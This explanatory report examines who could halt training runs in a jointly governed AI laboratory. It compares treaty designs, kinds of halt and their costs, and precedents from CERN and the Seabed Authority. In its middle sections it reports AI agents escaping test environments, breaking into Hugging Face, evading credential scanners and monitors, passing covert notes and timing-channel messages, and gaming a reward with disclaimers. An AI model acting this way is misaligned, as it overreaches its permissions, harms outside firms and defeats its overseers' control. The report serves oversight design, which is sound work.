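# Who can halt a training run in a multinational AI laboratory

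## What a jointly run AI laboratory is and who could stop its work

A joint laboratory is an AI laboratory that several states own and govern under an agreement between them. The idea is usually called "CERN for AI", after the physics centre near Geneva where European states pool their money for particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. The states would pool chips, researchers and funds for frontier training runs, the computing jobs that produce or further train a model at least as capable as the best so far. No group of states is known to have carried out such a run together. Several people have described how it might work, one of them in enough detail to include a draft treaty, but the designs leave a gap over who can order a halt if something looks wrong partway through a run. A halt here means stopping the work on safety grounds, temporarily or permanently.

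### Why states might want one

The most obvious reason to run a laboratory jointly is cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Perhaps a handful of companies could raise that much. Allied states that split the bill would each risk less money.

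The reason for a joint laboratory that bears most on halts is that it could have more time. Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that several companies are now at about the same level and so have little room to stop and check their work, whereas a single project with a long lead could take its time. *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, counts the ability to pause for even a few months among the main benefits of a monopoly. If they are right, the power to halt is a large part of what members would gain by joining, and a laboratory that nobody could stop would lose that benefit. Brundage adds that the number and competence of outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down.

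Supporters also care about who ends up in control. Brundage argues that because everyone bears some of the risk from superhuman AI, the project should answer to all of humanity and share its benefits. Forethought worries more that one country could gain sole control of such systems and slide into dictatorship, or impose one on the world.

### Five designs, and one laboratory on the way

The most sweeping design is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models, under a treaty open to every state and with the United States and China as possible champions. It would develop safe kinds of AI system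 slowly, while its members banned all other training runs above a set amount of computing. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4.

Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, through which states jointly owned communications satellites. Nine founding members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would finance the project, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and invite other countries, including China, to buy in. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold.

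*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a blueprint for a jointly run laboratory, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The laboratory's members would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They would spend €30–35 billion in the first three years on trustworthy general-purpose AI and on strengthening European industry, while private developers continued their own work.

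Brundage would start with a small coalition of companies and countries, preferably under American leadership, and hopes every country will eventually join. He cares most about the order of work. Secure chips and data centres come first, then a joint safety plan, and only then a push to develop AI well beyond human ability, for civilian use around the world.

Belfield has in mind a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and the leading Western companies, somewhat like the programme that built the F-35 fighter. It would bring frontier training runs together in secure facilities and keep a clear lead over rivals. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable.

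France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The states are setting up a public consortium that would be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, so the project fits the definition of a joint laboratory fairly well. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start and initial funding of more than €1 billion.

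It is unclear whether the laboratory will do frontier training runs. The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously, far fewer than Belfield's tens of millions. Libnanews reports that the laboratory will recruit researchers, choose projects and share out computing time, and that an advisory committee will help to choose its leadership and first research lines. It does not list stopping work on safety grounds among the tasks of either.

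### The organs and the work

Petropoulos and colleagues describe the laboratory's internal bodies most fully. The highest is a council in which the member states vote. In their version, it consists of one political representative for each state, perhaps with a seat for the European Commission to break ties. The council appoints and can replace the director, who heads the staff. It also approves the laboratory's safety rules and any significant decision to scale up. Two boards of independent experts work alongside the director. Their Scaling and Deployment Board is the closest to a safety board, meaning a standing body that reviews risk. Its members do not answer to the director. They advise on scaling, audit the safety rules and, jointly with the director of security, ensure that staff follow them.

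Petropoulos and colleagues want to keep the council out of day-to-day operations, which they think political interference would ruin, and would have the director report to it every quarter. It is unclear whether halting a training run counts as operations, since stopping a job on a computer cluster looks operational, but abandoning a run that has occupied most of the machines for months looks like a strategic decision. With quarterly reports, the council might also learn of a dangerous run only after it had ended, unless somebody had a duty to alert it sooner.

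Forethought and Belfield add another body, a contracted company. The staff who operate the training run may then work for a private firm, and the council's orders reach them only through a contract.

Such an order could stop several activities. In pre-training, computers adjust the model weights (the numbers that make up the model) until it predicts text and other data well. This takes months and, by Belfield's account, a large fraction of a developer's computing power. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer marks the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Petropoulos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that progress had come to depend heavily on it. In testing, staff or outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities. Belfield wants tests before, during and after a run, so testing overlaps with the training stages. Internal use begins when the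 laboratory's own staff start using the model, often for further AI research. Release ranges from access over a network, to giving the weights to licensed firms, to publishing them for anyone. Brundage points out that publishing the weights cannot be undone.

The designers have paid more attention to the end of this sequence than to the middle. Forethought's draft treaty makes deploying a model and releasing its weights two separate major decisions. It does not list internal use, even though a model that speeds up research inside the laboratory could matter a great deal before any customer sees it. A halt may still be needed after release, since Hausenloy and colleagues observe that some abilities of current models were discovered only after millions of people had used them.

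### Three meanings of a power to halt

"Power to halt" can mean the right to keep a run from starting until some body agrees, the right to stop a run already under way, or the physical ability to stop the computers, with or without the right to do so. A person or group can easily have one of these powers without the others. For example, a council can vote to stop a run that the engineers then leave going, and a technician with access to the power supply can end a run without any authority to do so.

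Refusing to let a run start is the easiest kind of halt to organise, because the members have not yet spent the money and nobody needs to act within hours. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also proposes MAGIC, would let innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. But that decision rests on a forecast of what the run will produce. Hausenloy and colleagues think that checks afterwards are not enough either, because a system might improve rapidly during training. They call for constant oversight and for methods to abort a run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities, but do not say who would control them.

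| Design | Refuse a start | Stop work under way | Physical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No holder named | Wanted, but no holder named | Wanted, but no holder named |
| Forethought | Approves members' own large runs; no rule for the project's runs in the draft treaty | Not among the treaty's major decisions | Leaders of all founding members |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Council, for significant scaling | Not among any organ's listed duties | No holder named |
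| Brundage | No holder named | No holder named | No holder named |
| Belfield | US government, as main decision-maker | US government, by implication | US agencies, by implication |

Only Forethought expressly gives anyone the physical means to halt a run. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, but the draft treaty attached to the note has no clause on the switches, and so no rule about when a member may use one. The entries for Belfield are inferences. He expects the US government to take the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, and he would put the clusters on American soil with American agencies in charge of their security, so those agencies could presumably turn the machines off. Petropoulos and colleagues come closest to a proper rule for starting a run. Brundage expects the project to slow down if safety work falls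 behind, but does not say who would decide that it had.

### Speed against abuse

Any rule for halting work will sometimes halt safe work (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to halt dangerous work (a miss). Better tests can reduce both kinds of mistake, but for evidence of a given quality, making it easier to halt work leads to fewer misses and more false alarms.

In a jointly run laboratory, a member state could call a strategic halt, stopping work in the name of safety to gain an advantage over another member. A single company mostly avoids this problem. Brundage warns that a company or country with its own secret AI project could use its votes to slow the joint one and gain time to catch up. He tentatively suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people who would have no stake beyond wanting humanity to do well. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the members suspend or expel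 a state for deliberately obstructing the mission, but this assumes that somebody can tell obstruction from caution. That may be impossible when a member calls a halt on thin evidence, because the halted run may be what would have produced the evidence needed to settle the question.

To respond to a danger that develops quickly, the power to halt a run should go to people close to the work, or to many holders who can each act alone. Guarding against abuse instead means requiring several parties to agree first, which takes time. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution. He finds that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects Washington to decide. An ally alarmed by a particular run could object, or withdraw its money and staff, but the run would presumably continue.

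A deadlock in the laboratory's council stops the training run if continuing requires a vote, but lets it continue if stopping requires one.

### Whether a joint laboratory is the wrong project

Some critics would rather not build a joint laboratory at all. They say AI safety lacks enforcement and political will, and a new research centre would provide neither. In their view, a joint laboratory would reduce the danger if it absorbed the leading companies and everyone else stopped, but companies and governments will not agree to that. Companies and governments might agree to one more laboratory, some way behind the leaders, but that would add a competitor and use up political attention. These critics would prefer to negotiate a treaty with red lines, then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

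Recent events give this some support. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for inspection of frontier AI, through mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Judging by its computing budget, the European laboratory looks like the catch-up project the critics predict.

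Supporters answer that a joint project should be compared with the alternatives. Forethought compares it with a US-only government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led global project, and tentatively prefers it to all of them. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These are one author's judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate. Forethought has become less sure of its preference since first drafting its note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

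The reply is stronger on whether states have to choose. Belfield proposes an inspectorate and an allied project together, with the inspectors possibly overseeing the project. The Dutch government, which published the September call, co-chaired the launch of the European laboratory about ten weeks later. The critics are stronger on feasibility, which affects how useful a halt is. A laboratory that trails the private leaders can stop its own run at any time, but it gains almost nothing by doing so because the leaders carry on. A halt gains the most time in designs like MAGIC, where nobody else may train at the frontier, but states seem least likely to accept those designs.

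## What a halt stops, how quickly and at what cost

Halting a joint laboratory's work could mean anything from suspending one computing job for an hour to destroying a data centre. The best evidence on how halts work in practice comes from companies. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI then stopped work in several ways over several weeks, and did so again in September. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also imposed halts.

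### Forms of halt, from mildest to most severe

The mildest halt is to suspend the job and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and whatever else the computers need to resume from the same point. The model stops learning, and any tool use that was part of the job stops too. Staff can undo the halt by restarting the job, and they lose only the work done since the last checkpoint.

Suspending a model does not undo what it has already done. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents stole a signing key on 13 July and left it in a store that other agents could read. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key and used it to make themselves administrators again.

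Suspension also preserves whatever the model has learned. The model behind most of the attack had trained during a period when agents could pass each other notes through a shared software store. When OpenAI closed that channel, agents running the model found another within three days. To remove a habit like this, staff have to go back to a checkpoint from before the model picked it up. Anthropic did so in February 2026, discarding three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Staff can only choose the right checkpoint if they know when the habit began. OpenAI's agents posted their first note to each other on 12 May, and the company's incident leaders still did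 not understand what the notes meant in early July, so a rollback there might have discarded up to two months of training.

Cutting a model's access to tools and the internet is a broader measure than suspending one job, because it can apply to every job that uses the model. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then went through the remaining jobs individually. A complete cut ends the danger that the model will attack outsiders, and training that needs no outside connection can continue. Staff can undo the cut by reopening the connection.

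Cutting off a model's access completely is difficult. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet connection, so they went through Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages for them. OpenAI's post about models that work unattended for long periods describes one that got around a scanner looking for access credentials by splitting a credential in two. Since October OpenAI has trained its frontier models offline, using a stored collection of web pages. Even so, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI had set to test the new barriers escaped from virtual machines and exchanged messages by timing how quickly data loaded from a processor's cache. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks to its monitoring.

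Cutting access also doesn't stop programs already running elsewhere. On 11 July an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers. The script fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. Disconnecting the laboratory would have stopped the agents from sending more commands, but somebody at Hugging Face still had to find and remove the script.

Locking the weights means encrypting them or moving them to storage that very few people can open, so that nobody can restart the model without permission. This ends unauthorised use inside the laboratory and makes theft harder. Staff can undo it as long as somebody holds the keys. It does not affect stolen copies, and the laboratory can easily miss some of its own. OpenAI reported that the weights of the model family behind the attack were locked by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint that was still handling a little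 traffic. It also had to stop work on models derived from the original. A joint laboratory that kept copies in several member states would have more places to search.

Withdrawing a model from use cuts off access for staff, customers or both. This ends misuse through the laboratory's own service and any harm the model does while working for users. Withdrawal can be partial. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI uses narrower restrictions for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at release. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that can stop a single task, and a rule that only a small group of testers gets the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

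A laboratory can restore a withdrawn model in minutes, although its users may have switched to something else by then. Users keep whatever they produced with the model. Withdrawal no longer works once the laboratory has published the weights. Holding back a release avoids this problem, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built stronger safeguards.

The most severe halts are deleting the weights and destroying the hardware. Deleting the weights permanently ends the danger from that model if no copy survives, but the staff would still know how to train another, and any models already derived from it would remain. Destroying the computers prevents large training runs until somebody replaces them, but a copy of the weights held elsewhere would still work, since running a model takes far fewer machines than training it.

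Neither can be undone, and deletion also destroys evidence. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the model's reasoning during training to measure how its misbehaviour had grown, and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess the agents' conduct. Such evidence would matter even more in a joint laboratory, because if one member state called a strategic halt and the laboratory deleted the weights, the other members might never learn whether the danger had been real. OpenAI isolated and re-encrypted the weights rather than deleting them.

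### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with its usual safeguards off to measure the model's full ability. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the people on call traced it to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move around the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

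Artifactory crashed late on 4 July under the load from the agents. OpenAI took it offline the next day, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. The halt lasted about two days and stopped the tool rather than the model. It failed because the model was good at finding new flaws.

The agents found working credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July they were executing commands on its servers. They continued until 13 July, taking credentials and private code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

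OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after agents had begun attacking the company's own infrastructure. Its responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert and just over eight days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers. Between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and worked out that its own models were probably responsible.

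OpenAI then widened the halt. It blocked the test everywhere by the end of 20 July, shut down all reported work with the model family by 23 July, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the attack. This model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models that it did intend to release. On 18 August it announced that this pause had lasted two weeks, but didn't give the dates. It paused the work because of the attack and early evidence that Astra might be able to find and exploit serious security flaws without human help. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs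 and work on customer products continued throughout. The longest part of this halt, by far, affected work that had not caused the attack.

Who made these decisions is only partly public. Responders stopped the test runs on 19 July. Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended the wider pause on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But according to its technical report, OpenAI still has to clarify who may pause or end an activity after a misalignment incident and who may approve its return. OpenAI has one chief executive and had not settled this before its agents attacked another firm. A laboratory with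 several governments above it would probably find it harder to settle during an incident.

### The September pause

OpenAI responded with a stricter rule. When its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the behaviour, so the pause should come at most about an hour after the system picks it up.

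A month later, on 20 September, an internal research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool returned nothing useful. It found that the environment's DNS service, which translates web addresses into numbers, was passing queries to the outside world, and used the service to put questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this in less than 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it soon afterwards. The system that should have stopped the run automatically failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the same figures.

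It is unclear whether OpenAI classed this as the kind of alert that starts the 30-minute clock. If it did, staff took several times longer than the limit. OpenAI said in its technical report that its new monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an earlier page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June staff got an early warning and decided to carry on.

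CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* describes the pause that followed as covering work with tools on OpenAI's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, once it had tested and repaired its defences. OpenAI will not resume training the model that got out. No named person has publicly taken responsibility for ordering or ending the pause.

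OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Member states relying on similar public notices would learn that a dangerous model was training again long after they could usefully have objected.

Monitors may also fail to raise the alarm. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

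### Anthropic's halts

OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted Anthropic to carry out a review in July, which found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests run by an outside partner. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic reported the cases on 30 July. Its later account does not date the break-ins, so it is unclear how long passed before the tests were halted, but nobody had halted them because of the break-ins before the review.

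Anthropic paused all outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks and the software in which the model attempts them) for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test and most reinforcement learning were running again, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the same scope but relies on the company's post. Anthropic did not say who made the decision.

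Anthropic's halts were narrower than OpenAI's, and this seems to have been deliberate. In mid-August, while OpenAI had its largest run on hold, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The two companies had similar problems and knowledge but disagreed publicly over how much to stop, and members of a joint laboratory could disagree just as honestly.

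A halt can also be limited to changes in the training environments. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for a month because it was creating them faster than its systems could check them. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated them only after repair. Such a freeze stops new risks from entering a run but does not address a model that is already misbehaving.

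### What idle computers cost

The simplest cost of a halt is wasted computing time. If a training run uses 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models train, and each costs $2 an hour, a day's halt wastes 100,000 × 24 × $2, or $4.8 million. The number of chips is realistic, since OpenAI says that Astra's training run used more than 100,000, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The price is an assumption, not a current market figure, so the table also shows half and double that price.

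| Length of halt | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| One day | $2.4 million | $4.8 million | $9.6 million |
| 11 days, as in September | $26.4 million | $52.8 million | $105.6 million |
| Two weeks, as in August | $33.6 million | $67.2 million | $134.4 million |

These costs assume that the laboratory leaves every machine idle. In practice, it would give many of them other work, as OpenAI did when it continued with smaller runs. Rolling back costs more than suspending because the laboratory pays twice for the same stretch of training. Discarding three days, as Anthropic did, would cost $14.4 million on a run of this size at $2 an hour.

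Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack, as much as one to three days of idle machines would cost in this example. That estimate leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, the repairs and the weeks of delay. Stopping the run for half an hour 48 times would waste as much computing as one idle day, so short false alarms are cheap, at least if the job restarts cleanly from a checkpoint.

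Detecting trouble early enough to stop it also costs money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it uses to run the monitored models. If all 100,000 accelerators were running such models, monitoring would cost another $960,000 a day, so five days of it would cost as much as one day's standstill.

A delay costs more than the idle machines alone. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure for either. Petropoulos and colleagues would spend €30–35 billion on a joint laboratory over three years, or roughly €27–32 million a day. If each day of a complete standstill counts as a day's budget lost, two weeks would cost about €380–450 million. This estimate already includes the cost of idle computers, so the two sums should not be added. It is probably too high, because the buildings and chips would remain and some staff could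 do other work.

The budget also omits the lead a laboratory loses to its competitors. A laboratory with a three-month lead loses about 15% of it in a two-week pause if its rivals keep training. This loss nearly disappears under MAGIC's ban on large runs elsewhere. Companies are very sensitive to losing ground. Axios notes that Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026.

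### How fast an emergency power must act

At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Inside OpenAI on 19 July, they were reading the company's secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. If the responders had followed the 30-minute rule that day, they would have stopped the run about two hours before that. An emergency power to halt a model that is using tools therefore needs to work within an hour of an alert, preferably within 30 minutes, including at night and at weekends. These models were running with reduced safeguards, so a finished product might do less damage in the same time, but more capable models may do the same damage faster.

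No council of member states can meet that deadline reliably. The order has to come from people already on duty or from an automatic system, and the September failure shows the need for a second way to stop the run if the automatic one fails. An emergency order should cover suspending the job, cutting off its tools and network access, and withdrawing a released model that is taking part in an attack. The first two cost little and can be reversed. Locking the weights can take a little longer once nothing is running, but should happen the same day if there is any sign of theft. OpenAI needed three days after connecting its models to the attack, and nine to find the last checkpoint.

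Other decisions can wait for a meeting. The laboratory can delay the start of a larger run, as OpenAI did with its biggest one for weeks, and the delay itself posed no danger. Release can wait because a model kept inside the laboratory does not become more dangerous to the public while the members talk. A decision to halt pre-training can usually wait too, since a model that is only learning to predict text is not acting on anything, but staff need an emergency stop again if they test an early checkpoint with tools. Keeping a suspended run closed for weeks costs tens of millions of dollars and can shift the balance between members, so a higher body than the night shift should decide it.

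Deletion can wait longest, because locked weights do little harm and a mistaken deletion would be permanent. The exception is a laboratory about to lose physical control of its computers, for example to an invading army. Staff might then have only minutes to destroy the weights, so the council would need to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

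## Emergency stops by operators and the director

A monitoring program or an operator on shift could halt a joint laboratory's work fastest, by suspending a job within minutes. The director would then have a few hours to confirm or lift the stop, and would tell the council the same day. No joint AI laboratory has tried this procedure, but parts of it have precedents. CERN uses automatic stops to protect its largest accelerator. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, gives its secretary-general emergency powers that last up to 90 days or until its council acts.

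### Automatic triggers

CERN's Large Hadron Collider drives two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel. At full energy, each beam holds about as much energy as 80 kilograms of explosives, so a stray beam could wreck the machine (Wenninger, *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*, 2016).

The protection system requires each experiment on the ring to send a continuous signal that allows the beam to run, according to *The Beam Conditions Monitor of the LHCb Experiment* (2010). If one experiment withdraws its signal, the beam stops for all of them. Wenninger counts 189 such inputs, including sensors for stray particles, the tunnel's access control system, and buttons for the operators. When any input triggers a stop, magnets divert the beam into a block of carbon within about 270 microseconds, or three laps of the ring.

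A joint laboratory could let a training job continue only while its monitors keep renewing permission, so that the job stops if they stop renewing it. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026. If the stop command was lost, this rule would have ended the run anyway. The rule would not help if the monitors missed the problem and kept renewing permission.

The stop also has to work when the system that runs the job fails. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the separate safety system at ATLAS, one of the collider's largest experiments. It has built-in backups and can shut down equipment independently of the detector's everyday controls. This independence matters even more for AI, because an agent that had made itself an administrator, as OpenAI's did in July, might disable a stop program that ran on the same machines.

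CERN also limits when staff may switch protections off. Wenninger explains that they can ignore certain inputs only while the beam is too weak to damage the machine. To find that limit, engineers fired a beam into a target of copper, zinc and stainless steel and noted the intensity that damaged the copper. This limit proved too strict for setting up the collider, so CERN added a looser one for that purpose.

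OpenAI did roughly the opposite when it ran its July test with the usual safeguards off. A laboratory that strictly followed CERN's rule could never run such a test, so it would not learn how dangerous its strongest models were. It could probably make an exception for tests on computers with no physical connection to anything else.

Automatic triggers will sometimes stop safe work. In 2012 the protection system ended two-thirds of the collider's high-intensity sessions, and operators ended the rest. Roughly one stop in seven was false, caused by a fault in the protection equipment, and most of those faults occurred because radiation upset the electronics. By October 2024, CERN (2024) reported few premature stops and had largely dealt with the radiation problem. Staff also raised many of the thresholds for stray particles as they learned how much the magnets could take. False alarms in a laboratory's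 first year may therefore come from faults it can repair, and it would be a mistake to abandon the triggers because of them.

More seriously, triggers only cover failures somebody has thought of. In September 2008 a bad joint between two of the collider's magnets set off an electric arc during tests without a beam. The arc damaged about 700 metres of the machine, and repairs and further preparation lasted until November 2009. Sakharov notes that helium escaped much faster than in the worst case an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

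For a training run, the best triggers are probably events that a program can detect without interpreting the model's intentions, such as a connection to an outside address, a new administrator account or a gap in the monitoring data. At OpenAI in June, a trigger for unauthorised administrator access would have suspended the test about two weeks before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the people on call, who advised letting the test continue, might well have lifted the stop, so a trigger's effectiveness also depends on the rule for overriding it.

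### Operators on shift

Operators have to catch whatever the triggers miss. They need to see what the model is doing as it happens, and they need written authority to suspend a job without asking anyone first. If a private company runs the computers, its contract has to give its staff that authority, or they may wait for approval from their own managers.

Many workplaces already have a rule of this kind, called stop-work authority. The *Environment, Safety, and Health Policy* of Jefferson Lab, a US accelerator laboratory, makes everyone on site responsible for stopping any activity that could endanger people, property or the environment, and promises that they need not fear retribution. It is less clear how often people use this authority.

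Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, observe that few researchers have studied what it is like to stop a job. One of the three spent three months at a water utility, riding along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, and a crew stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed.

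Crews usually stopped because another crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would outlast their shift. They thought of this as ordinary planning, and nobody asked them to justify it. The researcher saw only one stop that followed from a safety checklist, for a job inside a railway corridor that required a rail observer. All but one of the crews said some items on their checklists were impossible to carry out. Crews were more inclined to carry on when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when a job was urgent and no other crew was free.

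An operator who stops a frontier training run has no other crew to turn to, and many expensive machines will sit idle. Havinga and colleagues studied only one utility and admit that it is hard to know how far their findings apply elsewhere. But they suggest that organisations make stopping easier by giving workers another way to finish the job. An AI laboratory could keep an isolated cluster ready, so that an operator who dislikes what a model is doing can move the job there and let it continue without tools. It could also have other work ready for the idle machines.

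Fear also keeps people from stopping work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for doing so. Havinga and colleagues summarise earlier focus groups in which workers worried about how others would react, whether anyone would believe them and whether they would keep their jobs. A written policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping. However, such policies often also create a duty to stop, and management can then blame a worker who failed to stop before an accident.

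At the water utility, operators trusted the promise because they knew of colleagues who had stopped when they were tired and had not suffered for it. A joint laboratory could build the same trust by visibly backing the first operator who halts a run that turns out to be safe. Unlike the utility, the laboratory may have some staff on loan from a government or a contractor, which could punish them once they return. The members would therefore have to promise protection on behalf of those employers too.

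### The director's decision

A shift operator sees one job, while the director can stop every job that uses the same model, withdraw the model from staff and have the weights locked. The director can also weigh a warning against the losses the halt will cause. Because the council can replace a director, it has some influence over how a director uses these powers. It would not have that influence over a dozen anonymous engineers.

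At CERN, the Director-General heads the staff and has ultimate responsibility for safety. Under CERN's published policy, the safety unit reports directly to the Director-General and monitors compliance with the rules. It also grants safety clearance on the Director-General's behalf for experiments and installations with major safety implications, according to CERN's *Safety at work*. The policy contains no explicit power to stop work, though the Director-General presumably has one. In practice, specialists make many of the technical decisions. Wenninger describes a small expert panel that set how quickly the collider's beams grew stronger, and CERN's management almost always accepted its recommendations.

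The International Seabed Authority's regulations for companies exploring for metal-rich nodules are more explicit. A company must promptly report any incident that threatens serious harm to the marine environment. The secretary-general must then immediately tell the council and all other members, and take whatever temporary measures are practical and reasonable. The council, advised by a legal and technical commission, can issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations. If the company disobeys, the council can arrange for others to carry out the necessary measures.

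Under the International Seabed Authority's exploration rules, a coastal state that fears harm to its own waters can send the secretary-general its reasons in writing. The mining company and the state that sponsors it may examine the evidence and reply, and if there are clear grounds for expecting serious harm, the secretary-general has to act. A joint laboratory could give its members a similar right to put evidence before the director. But the director would need to stop the run before hearing replies, because AI agents can do a lot of damage while governments are still responding.

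### What happened when the Seabed Authority used its power

In November 2023 Greenpeace activists in kayaks and small boats began protesting around a ship doing exploration work for Nauru Ocean Resources, a company sponsored by the Pacific state of Nauru. Some boarded the ship. The company alerted the Authority at 13:00 Jamaican time on 25 November. Michael Lodge, the secretary-general, wrote to Greenpeace the following evening, and on 27 November he issued emergency measures and notified the council's president.

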